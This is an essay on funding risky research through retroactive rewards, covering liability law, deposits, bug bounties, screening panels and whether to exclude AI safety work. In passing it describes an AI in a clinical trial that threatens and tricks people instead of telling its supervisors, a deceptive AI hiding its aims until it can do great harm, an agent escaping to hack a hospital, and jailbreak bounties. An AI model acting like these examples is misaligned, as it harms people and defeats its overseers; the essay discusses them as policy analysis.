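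Compulsory insurance is useless when the harm is human extinction. Nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer could cover that risk for free without losing money. A deposit would be no better, since losing it wouldn't matter to an investor who had died. Drescher's rule at least avoids this problem.

Liability also fails when nobody can show who caused the harm. If a tool that costs little to build brings powerful AI a week closer, it may harm everyone slightly, but nobody could prove it or calculate the tool's share of the damage. If the chance of tracing the harm were 1%, even the malaria formula would require a deposit of $1.1 billion. A board setting fines for such effects would mostly be guessing, as the dispute between Christiano and Habryka suggests.

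### Platforms that ask for no deposit

A critic of the deposit proposal thought it would fail because someone else could open a competing certificate platform that charged only a small fee instead of a deposit, and profit-seeking investors would move there.

Someone replied that investors can make money only if a retro funder eventually buys the certificates, and that altruistic funders would avoid a platform that ignored harm. Without those buyers, the certificates would be worth nothing, and trading them would be "entirely a confidence game". The critic accepted this and dropped the objection.

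The person who replied was less sure about platforms that take harm into account but judge it differently. If one platform refused most basic AI work as too dangerous, another might accept it, and many charities and governments would see nothing wrong with buying there. The second platform could easily become the larger one, because it would need only one rich buyer who thought faster AI was good for the world.

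The commenter who proposed deposits agreed that they work best when everyone knows the retro funder in advance. In an open market, careful teams could still offer a deposit to show confidence, and funders could take their work more seriously. This would help funders recognise some of the good projects, but a reckless team could look for a funder who didn't ask for one.

### Weil's punitive damages

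Nobody can collect damages after an extinction, so Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to charge for part of the risk earlier. His paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes extra damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for anyone to pay for, or would leave no working courts to enforce payment.

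In one of his examples, an AI system is running a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers. Instead of telling its human supervisors, it tricks or threatens people into taking part, and some of them become ill. The victims' losses are ordinary ones that a court can measure. But a system that would do this might also have done something much worse, and its developers were lucky to discover the problem with so little harm done.

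Courts already award punitive damages, which go beyond what the victim lost, but normally only for malicious or reckless behaviour. Weil would allow them here even without such behaviour. He would also hold developers strictly liable for certain AI harms, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness, and would require developers to carry insurance.

Suppose a new AI model has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The model also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $10 million accident for the same underlying reason. To make the company bear the expected cost of the catastrophe, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened. The company would then be willing to spend about $1 billion to remove the cause of both.

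The shared cause matters because the company could otherwise avoid the damages with a cheap fix that prevented the smaller accidents but did nothing about the catastrophe. Weil would therefore set higher damages when preventing the smaller harm would also have done more to prevent the catastrophe.

A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI supports the same general idea. It argues that AI companies should face consequences for limited harms that suggest a catastrophe was reasonably likely, even if California's attorney general can't prove that their safety plans were inadequate. Otherwise, companies might focus on meeting formal requirements instead of making their systems safe.

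American constitutional law is an obstacle. In this example the punitive damages are a thousand times the victim's loss, and the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards far above nine times the loss would be acceptable. Courts have sometimes compared punitive damages with the harm that could have happened, which would help Weil's argument, but no company has yet had to pay damages for risking human extinction.

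Judges and juries would also have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If one expert put the chance of catastrophe at one in 10,000 and another at one in a million, the damages would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Knowing about the accident could make jurors overestimate the risk, as it did in the drawbridge experiment. A small company might be unable to pay either amount, so Weil's plan also needs compulsory insurance.

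The proposal also relies on smaller accidents coming first. An AI system that was good at deception might behave well until it could do enormous harm. And if a reported accident could cost $10 billion, a company would have a strong reason to pay the victims quietly instead of reporting it. Companies already hide accidents, but Weil's damages would make hiding them much more profitable.

A retro funder could borrow the idea without going to court. If a thief broke into the researcher's server and took only a few passwords, the foundation could reduce her reward by the expected harm from the deceptive model being stolen. This would be better than treating the break-in as minor, provided she told the foundation about it.

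### Liability and medical inventions

The Institute for Law & AI considers lost innovation the strongest argument against strict liability, and replies that developers would pay only for the harm they cause. If a technology does more good than harm, its developers should still be able to make a profit.

This reply assumes that developers earn most of the benefit they create, but inventors often don't. Suppose a $1 million project has a 75% chance of doing $5 million of good and a 25% chance of doing $10 million of harm. After subtracting its cost, the project is worth $250,000 on average. An inventor who pays for all the harm but earns only half the benefit expects to lose $1.625 million, so won't start. Retroactive rewards can solve this by paying the inventor for the full benefit. Liability may therefore deter less good work when a retro funder pays generously than it does in ordinary business.

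The best evidence that liability can stop good work comes from medical implants, which Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022). Vitek, which made artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek small amounts of Teflon for the implants. DuPont won almost every case, but the lawsuits lasted about ten years and cost it more than $40 million. DuPont and several other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants or restricted their sales.

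After 1990, patents for implants fell by about 36% compared with patents for other medical devices. Patents for the materials used in implants did not fall noticeably, probably because implants were a tiny part of the suppliers' business. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most suppliers of these materials from lawsuits over implants.

A 36% fall in patents is large, but we can't tell from a patent count how many of the missing implants would have helped patients and how many would have failed like Vitek's. The case is better evidence about whom to hold liable. DuPont earned very little from each implant and didn't design any of them, so leaving the market was sensible. A donor who could be sued for $10 million after giving $10,000 to a safety project would withdraw too, however careful the project was.

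Liability can also encourage invention. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that inventors patented fewer medical devices after states limited how much patients could recover from doctors and hospitals, probably because doctors who face lawsuits are willing to pay for safer equipment. The two results are compatible because liability tends to encourage safety when it falls on people who can reduce the danger, and to drive people away when their share of the profit is small and they can't control the risk.

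### AI liability at the end of 2026

In October 2026 the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules for keeping AI safe, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Experts doubted that existing American law would cover AI agents that go rogue. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) expected the policy to lead to conflicts over who should pay.

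Several members of Congress have proposed ways to hold AI developers liable for harm. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, under civil and criminal law (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). An earlier bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI. Private parties and attorneys general could sue developers for a defective design or a failure to warn, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the committee's section-by-section summary, the law would apply to any case filed after it passed, regardless of when the harm took place.

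The most ambitious proposal is the SAFE AI Act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office first announced it in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promising civil penalties for companies that broke the rules. The discussion draft would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The bill is not law and has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would begin only after 18 months.

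The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has written a model bill for American states. It would make developers of the most advanced AI models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering an injury.

Other proposals would reduce liability in return for good behaviour. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes giving companies immunity if they accept measures such as outside audits. This could make companies more open about their practices. But a company with immunity would again have little to lose if a project that passed its audit did harm, so the audits would have to be good enough to make up for the company's weaker incentive to avoid harm.

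A 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software, including AI systems, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It exempts free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so it would not apply to many tools that safety researchers publish.

Private insurers have been cautious. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard policy forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A few specialist firms sell cover for AI systems, but insuring against an ordinary AI error is very different from insuring against a pandemic that a research paper helped somebody start.

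Almost none of this would apply to the lie-detector researcher. If an AI company trusted her faulty tool and released a deceptive model, the SAFE AI Act would hold the company liable. That would still be useful, because the company would have a reason to test her tool before relying on it, and it would have much more money than she does to pay for a mistake. The Future of Life Institute's bill would void any contract that passed the cost on to her.

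She would be more exposed to liability if she ran an AI system herself. If an agent in one of her experiments escaped and hacked a hospital, the Hawley–Murphy bill could apply to her as the agent's operator. Victims might also be able to sue her under ordinary negligence law for keeping a dangerous model on a badly protected server. In either case, she probably couldn't pay for much of the damage.

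The investor and the foundation are even less exposed to liability, because neither develops or operates the AI system. A foundation that pays in December for work finished in November can hardly have caused that work unless it promised the reward in advance, and none of these proposals targets people who make such promises. Retro funders who want participants to bear losses will have to require deposits or insurance in their own rules, and those can cover only harms that someone can trace and afford to pay for.

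## Excluding dangerous work from rewards

A retro funder can also refuse to reward dangerous work, however well it turns out. Unlike a deposit, a refusal works even when the possible harm is too large for anyone to pay for. But somebody has to decide which work is too dangerous.

### Fields, outputs and cases

The bluntest approach is to exclude a whole field. A commenter under *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* thought that certificates might do more harm than good for many projects on existential risk, but could greatly improve the funding of other public goods. The commenter suggested limiting or excluding those projects instead of abandoning certificates. This rule is easy to apply, because staff only need to know what a project is about. But it would allow Alexander's malaria drug, which nobody would call work on existential risk.

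Dangerous work can also appear inside a safe field. Manifund's two biggest certificate rounds by the end of 2023 concentrated on forecasting. One was for projects costing under $20,000. Its organisers thought the focus on forecasting made serious risks unlikely, and were prepared to ban a risky project if one appeared. A commenter asked whether such a market should pay for forecasts of which machine-learning techniques would be most transformative. AI companies could use a good forecast of that kind to decide where to invest.

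A funder can instead exclude certain types of output, as Drescher did by preferring papers, articles and books. She considered outreach a bad fit because nobody can say who owns the results. If someone hands out vegan leaflets and a reader starts handing out leaflets too, both could claim credit for the people the reader persuades. She also ruled out founding an organisation, because that work has no clear end. These rules would exclude an aggressive recruitment campaign or a new AI company, but a paper can still contain a dangerous idea or come from a dangerous experiment.

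The most flexible approach is to judge each project separately. In *Impact Markets*, Alexander noted that a market could refuse to list projects that were especially likely to do great harm. He added that the people running the market would have to be smart, which he called "a strong requirement".

### A contest for forum posts

Drescher's team, which called itself Impact Markets, limited its 2022 contest to one kind of output and reviewed entries case by case. It planned to spend about $10,000 on credit for posts published on the Effective Altruism Forum in May and June. Someone who wrote about a new project could sell credit for the post, but not for the project. The forum's moderators could remove a hazardous post, and the team could delete the post's certificate or decline to buy it. Before any purchase, authors had to describe the unusually good and unusually bad outcomes they could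 have expected when they started. The team published the entries so that its critics could judge the risks themselves.

Ofer wanted the team to ban posts about AI and biological risks as well, because authors could not reliably predict what the judges would consider risky. The team replied that this would be unusually cautious, since other forum contests had offered more money without excluding such topics and nothing terrible had happened. Ofer thought the forum's original prize was safer because its judges had assessed posts soon after publication, whereas the price of a certificate can be high because the post might look brilliant three years later.

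The contest announcement also showed how easily people can overlook a safety rule. It presented the aim as paying for outcomes rather than promises. The rule that a post could never be worth more than its ex ante value appeared under a heading about less important details, after a sentence telling readers they didn't have to read everything below. Ofer feared that future retro funders would remember the simple message and ignore the rule. The team answered that few people read its long explanations, and that someone with a chance of winning a few hundred dollars shouldn't have to study them. Excluding a field is easier to communicate, because a funder can write "no posts about AI or biology" in the first paragraph.

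### Programmes since 2022

Hypercerts are digital certificates that record who did a piece of work and who funded it. Hypercerts' *Retrospective Impact Funding* advises funders not to pay retrospectively for work that could do serious harm, because a system anyone can use without permission has no way to penalise people for harm afterwards. This rule is also hard to enforce in an open system, since nobody has to approve a certificate before a funder buys it. The same guidance recommends ordinary grants for work with predictable results. Following both recommendations would limit retroactive rewards to work with uncertain benefits and little possible harm, such as the malaria charities in the first section.

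Optimism, a network built on top of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has paid out far more. In early 2024, its third round of retroactive funding distributed 30 million of its tokens, then worth roughly $100 million, among 501 projects. Projects had to have benefited Optimism or the wider software community around it, and reviewers removed spam, false claims and applications outside that scope. These rules exclude most of the work that worried Ofer and Cotton-Barratt, but only because Optimism had no reason to pay for it, so a funder with broader aims would get little protection from copying them.

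Manifund's 2024 impact market listed projects that had not received a grant from Alexander. In *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)*, Alexander wrote that AI safety and effective altruism community building were "especially dangerous" for impact markets. Earlier rounds had avoided these fields, but this time the organisers would screen out projects that risked severe harm and encourage retro funders not to reward work that could have been harmful when it began. Retro funders were supposed to pay what they would have granted in advance, divided by the chance of success, so a project that deserved no grant would earn nothing.

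Alexander also expected proposals in these two fields to be more likely than others to end up on the market, because he was reluctant to fund them himself. This was partly because he found them hard to judge and partly because he might have conflicts of interest. The people screening the market would therefore receive many of the proposals that an experienced grantmaker had found hardest to assess.

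Manifund later advertised more than 50 proposals. Those in AI alignment included an online game in which players try to tell an AI model from a human, a YouTube series with an episode on AI risk, and a plan to distribute a Harry Potter fan novel in Bangalore, because many alignment researchers say the book led them into the field. The last two are outreach, which Drescher would have excluded. None of the three looks especially dangerous, but a list of accepted projects can't show how many dangerous ones the screening caught.

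Investors in that market could only donate their winnings to charity. This considerably weakens the selfish motive, but someone who badly wants money for a favourite cause may still be tempted by a harmful gamble.

The Corrigibility Research Fund works in a field that a ban on existential-risk projects would exclude. Researchers don't have to apply for its prizes, so the fund can't screen their work before it starts. It can still refuse to reward a reckless experiment, but it may not hear about it until the paper appears.

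### What bug bounties refuse to pay for

Software companies have long refused to reward successful but harmful work. In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders only for the security flaws they find in its systems, and usually pays more for more serious flaws. This gives bug hunters a reason to push their tests as far as they can.

A typical bug bounty programme lists the systems people may test. It forbids them to crash a service, trick employees or open more customer data than they need to prove that a flaw exists. They must report any flaw they find privately and give the company time to fix it. If they break the rules, they can lose the payment and the company's promise not to sue.

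In 2015 Facebook paid the security researcher Wesley Wineberg $2,500 for reporting a flaw that had let him break into a server belonging to Instagram, which Facebook owned. He had also used keys from the server to reach much more of Instagram's data, but Facebook refused to pay for those findings because he had gone beyond what he needed to prove the flaw. Wineberg objected that the rules had not clearly forbidden this. His findings were useful to Facebook, but paying for them would have encouraged other people to go just as far.

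Rules against harmful testing are of little use if a company would rather pay to keep a breach secret. In 2016, hackers downloaded data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty programme and kept the theft secret for a year. In 2022, a jury convicted its former security chief over the cover-up.

These rules would work for some research. A foundation could refuse to pay for the lie detector unless the researcher had kept her deceptive model on a secure server, and it could check the server's logs. It would be much harder to write a rule against discovering something that happens to help AI companies train stronger models. The researcher might not know she had done so until she finished, and the foundation could not find the damage by checking logs.

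A company running a bug bounty also has advantages a foundation lacks. It owns the system and suffers much of the damage, so it has a strong reason to enforce the rules. Breaking into a computer without permission is usually a crime, whereas most AI research is legal whether or not a foundation approves. Even so, bug hunters can look for a less scrupulous buyer. In 2019 the broker Zerodium offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner doing anything.

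AI companies have adapted these programmes for more dangerous work. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method of defeating the safeguards that stop a model from helping with, for example, biological weapons. Both companies chose who could take part, and OpenAI required a confidentiality agreement. They could reward work in a very dangerous field because they controlled who did it and who saw the results. A foundation that wants researchers to publish their findings would have to give up control over who sees them.

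### Approval, caps and invited buyers

A funder that requires approval before work starts can prevent harm directly, whereas one that reviews only finished projects has to rely on deterrence. Suppose the foundation reviews the malaria drug only after it has worked. The investor will be deterred only if the foundation has more than about a 73% chance of recognising the danger, because at any lower chance the gamble is still profitable on average.

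Early approval can stop some dangerous projects even if the panel is less reliable than that, but a rejected applicant loses little and can try again. If a panel catches a dangerous project 90% of the time, someone who submits ten versions has a 65% chance of getting at least one approved, assuming the panel's mistakes are independent. The panel would have to keep a record of whom it had rejected and why, and review each approved project again at the end in case the team had changed its plan.

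Impact Markets was ready to hide every certificate until the team approved it, cap the certificates' value and limit how often people could resell them. It also offered to form a screening committee and invite Ofer and Cotton-Barratt to join.

A cap on rewards would stop some expensive gambles. If no certificate could earn more than $50,000, nobody would spend $1 million on the malaria drug in the hope of a reward. But the lie detector would go unfunded too, because a $100,000 project with a one-in-four chance of success needs a reward of more than $400,000. A cap also wouldn't deter very cheap projects, which could include some of the most harmful ones. For example, a dangerous article that takes two weekends to write would still be worth writing for a $50,000 reward.

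A short delay before payment gives a risky project less time to turn out well by luck, but this helps only if nobody can resell the credit later. The 2022 contest allowed one month for judging, but its team kept the right to resell the credit it bought. Ofer asked the team to commit to retiring its certificates, which means marking them as permanently used up. The team saw the appeal, but thought it would look odd if even the people who had built the market didn't want to use it. It also considered letting only one named retro funder buy each certificate. This would stop careless funders from joining later, but the team suspected that harmful projects would move elsewhere.

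Inviting only trusted investors and retro funders would have a similar effect. Ofer agreed that this seemed safer, but worried that it might be a temporary stage before a decentralised market that nobody could control or close. In March 2022 Drescher's team had written that it was fairly convinced its work would one day lead to a market on a blockchain. It later dropped that plan, partly for safety reasons.

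### Rewards for exposing harmful projects

Drescher also wanted to pay people who exposed harmful projects that the screening had missed. The 2022 contest invited entries arguing that another entrant had cheated, and accepted them for a few days after the normal deadline.

Such a bounty would help overcome people's reluctance to criticise colleagues in public. Suppose the foundation offers $50,000 for evidence that the malaria drug carried a serious risk of cancer. A toxicologist who knew about the risk would have a good reason to come forward. But an investor with a $5 million certificate could offer her $500,000 to keep quiet. Bribing every toxicologist who might notice the risk would be much harder, so exposure bounties should work best when many people can recognise the danger. For an obscure AI experiment, the only people who know enough to recognise it may be those who own the certificate.

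An exposure bounty is also a retroactive reward that never falls below zero. Someone could accuse twenty projects of being dangerous, collect $50,000 for the one correct accusation and pay nothing for the nineteen false ones. Bug bounties have a similar problem. In January 2026 the volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bounty after a flood of worthless AI-written reports. A retro funder could charge a small fee for each accusation and refund it if the concern was reasonable.

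Publishing an accusation can also spread the hazard. One commenter who debated this with Ofer suggested that critics could post anonymously or write to the retro funder instead. Bug hunters already report flaws privately, which works because the company receiving the report can fix them. A private warning to a foundation works just as well if that foundation is the only possible buyer. In an open market, critics can't privately warn a future buyer nobody has heard of yet. A public warning would reach that buyer, but also people who want to cause harm.

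### How reliable a panel would have to be

A defender of impact markets argued that it isn't very hard to identify highly risky projects afterwards, at least compared with predicting them. Ofer strongly disagreed. Preventing a small disaster might do harm overall if that disaster would have frightened people into preventing a much larger one. A safety method that only partly works might give governments a false sense of security. Two experts could know all the facts about such a project and still disagree about whether it was a good idea.

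Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are harmful. It rejects 90% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Two harmful proposals and 882 harmless ones remain, so only about 0.2% are harmful. But investors will then choose the most exciting proposals. If they finance 80, including both harmful ones, 2.5% of the funded projects are harmful. At an average net harm of $5 million each, the $10 million promise from the fourth section would again do less good than ordinary grants. It would do better with only one harmful project left, so the panel would have to catch at least 19 of the 20.

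The panel could improve its chances of excluding dangerous work by rejecting anything doubtful. Even if it turned down half of the harmless proposals, investors would still have 490 to choose from and money for only 80. Mistaken rejections therefore do less harm than they first appear to, unless the panel rejects the best projects. It might, because projects that could achieve something enormous are also the most likely to worry a cautious panel.

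Extra caution helps only if the panel has some idea which projects are doubtful and is willing to tell colleagues that their work is dangerous. Ofer expected retro funders to avoid officially marking projects as harmful, even when the harm was clear, because people dislike costing others money. Excluding a whole field is less personal because nobody has to accuse a particular researcher of recklessness.

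### Drescher's bazaar and its imitators

Drescher compared a certificate platform to a bazaar whose owner worries about stolen goods. Thieves already sell these goods online or at other bazaars, but some will move to the new one if it is slightly more convenient. Once security makes the new bazaar less attractive than the alternatives, the thieves will stay away. Any further security would inconvenience honest sellers without reducing total theft. By this reasoning, a carefully screened platform does little harm even if bad projects can find money elsewhere.

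The comparison depends on the thieves already having somewhere else to go. Ofer replied that most people with a risky project on existential risk were not already looking for retroactive rewards, so a new platform could create the temptation instead of drawing people who were already tempted elsewhere. These people would also be ordinary researchers rather than thieves, and one who would never have considered a dangerous project might talk herself into it if it could earn $5 million.

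Ofer also worried that if a careful platform succeeded, other people would see that the idea works, and some might copy it without the screening. Drescher suggested that a platform could close fairly by finishing its current prize rounds and letting people keep copies of their certificates. Ofer replied that another team could then use those records to replace the closed market almost seamlessly.

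Suppose a careful platform lets one harmful project through each year, and its success inspires three careless platforms that each let five through. The careful platform has contributed to 16 harmful projects a year. If the careless platforms would have started anyway, it has contributed to only one. The careful platform might even reduce the total if retro funders come to expect screening and avoid platforms that don't screen.

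So far, Ofer's fear of careless imitators has not come true on any large scale, and some later programmes have repeated the warnings. Hypercerts refers its users to Ofer and Cotton-Barratt's argument, and Alexander mentioned the problem before his 2024 round opened. But these programmes began while the field was small and many of the people involved knew each other. Strangers who start platforms in the hope of billions of dollars in rewards might be much less careful.

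Cotton-Barratt had a different objection to starting early. He thought launching impact markets in 2022 was more likely to crowd out later, better-understood versions than to help them. Manifund's experience somewhat supports this, since interest had faded by 2026 even though no certificate market had caused a known disaster.

### Leaving AI safety out

Excluding AI safety from retroactive rewards would be a real loss. The field has many unknown researchers and more money than its grantmakers can easily distribute, so investors who know it well would be especially useful.

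Suppose that 40 of the 80 projects financed under the $10 million promise are in AI safety, including both harmful projects. The other 38 do $300,000 of good each, or $11.4 million. The $5 million promised to these 40 projects could instead pay for 50 ordinary grants that do $7.5 million of good. Excluding AI safety from the rewards would then give up $3.9 million of good to avoid two harmful projects. This is worthwhile if each does more than $1.95 million of net harm, which is very little for work that might affect how safely people develop powerful AI.

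If grantmakers are too busy to make those 50 grants, excluding AI safety from rewards sacrifices the full $11.4 million and is justified only if each harmful project would do more than $5.7 million of net harm. The exclusion is therefore much easier to defend if a funder also hires people to review more grant applications. Manifund already lists 295 technical AI safety projects, although few of its certificate rounds have been about AI.

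A funder could also exclude most of the field but allow work that is unlikely to reveal anything dangerous. It might reward people for repeating published safety experiments or finding mistakes in them, since other researchers can already read the original methods. The lie-detector researcher would still need a grant for her own idea, so a foundation would have to examine her plan before she trained a model to lie.
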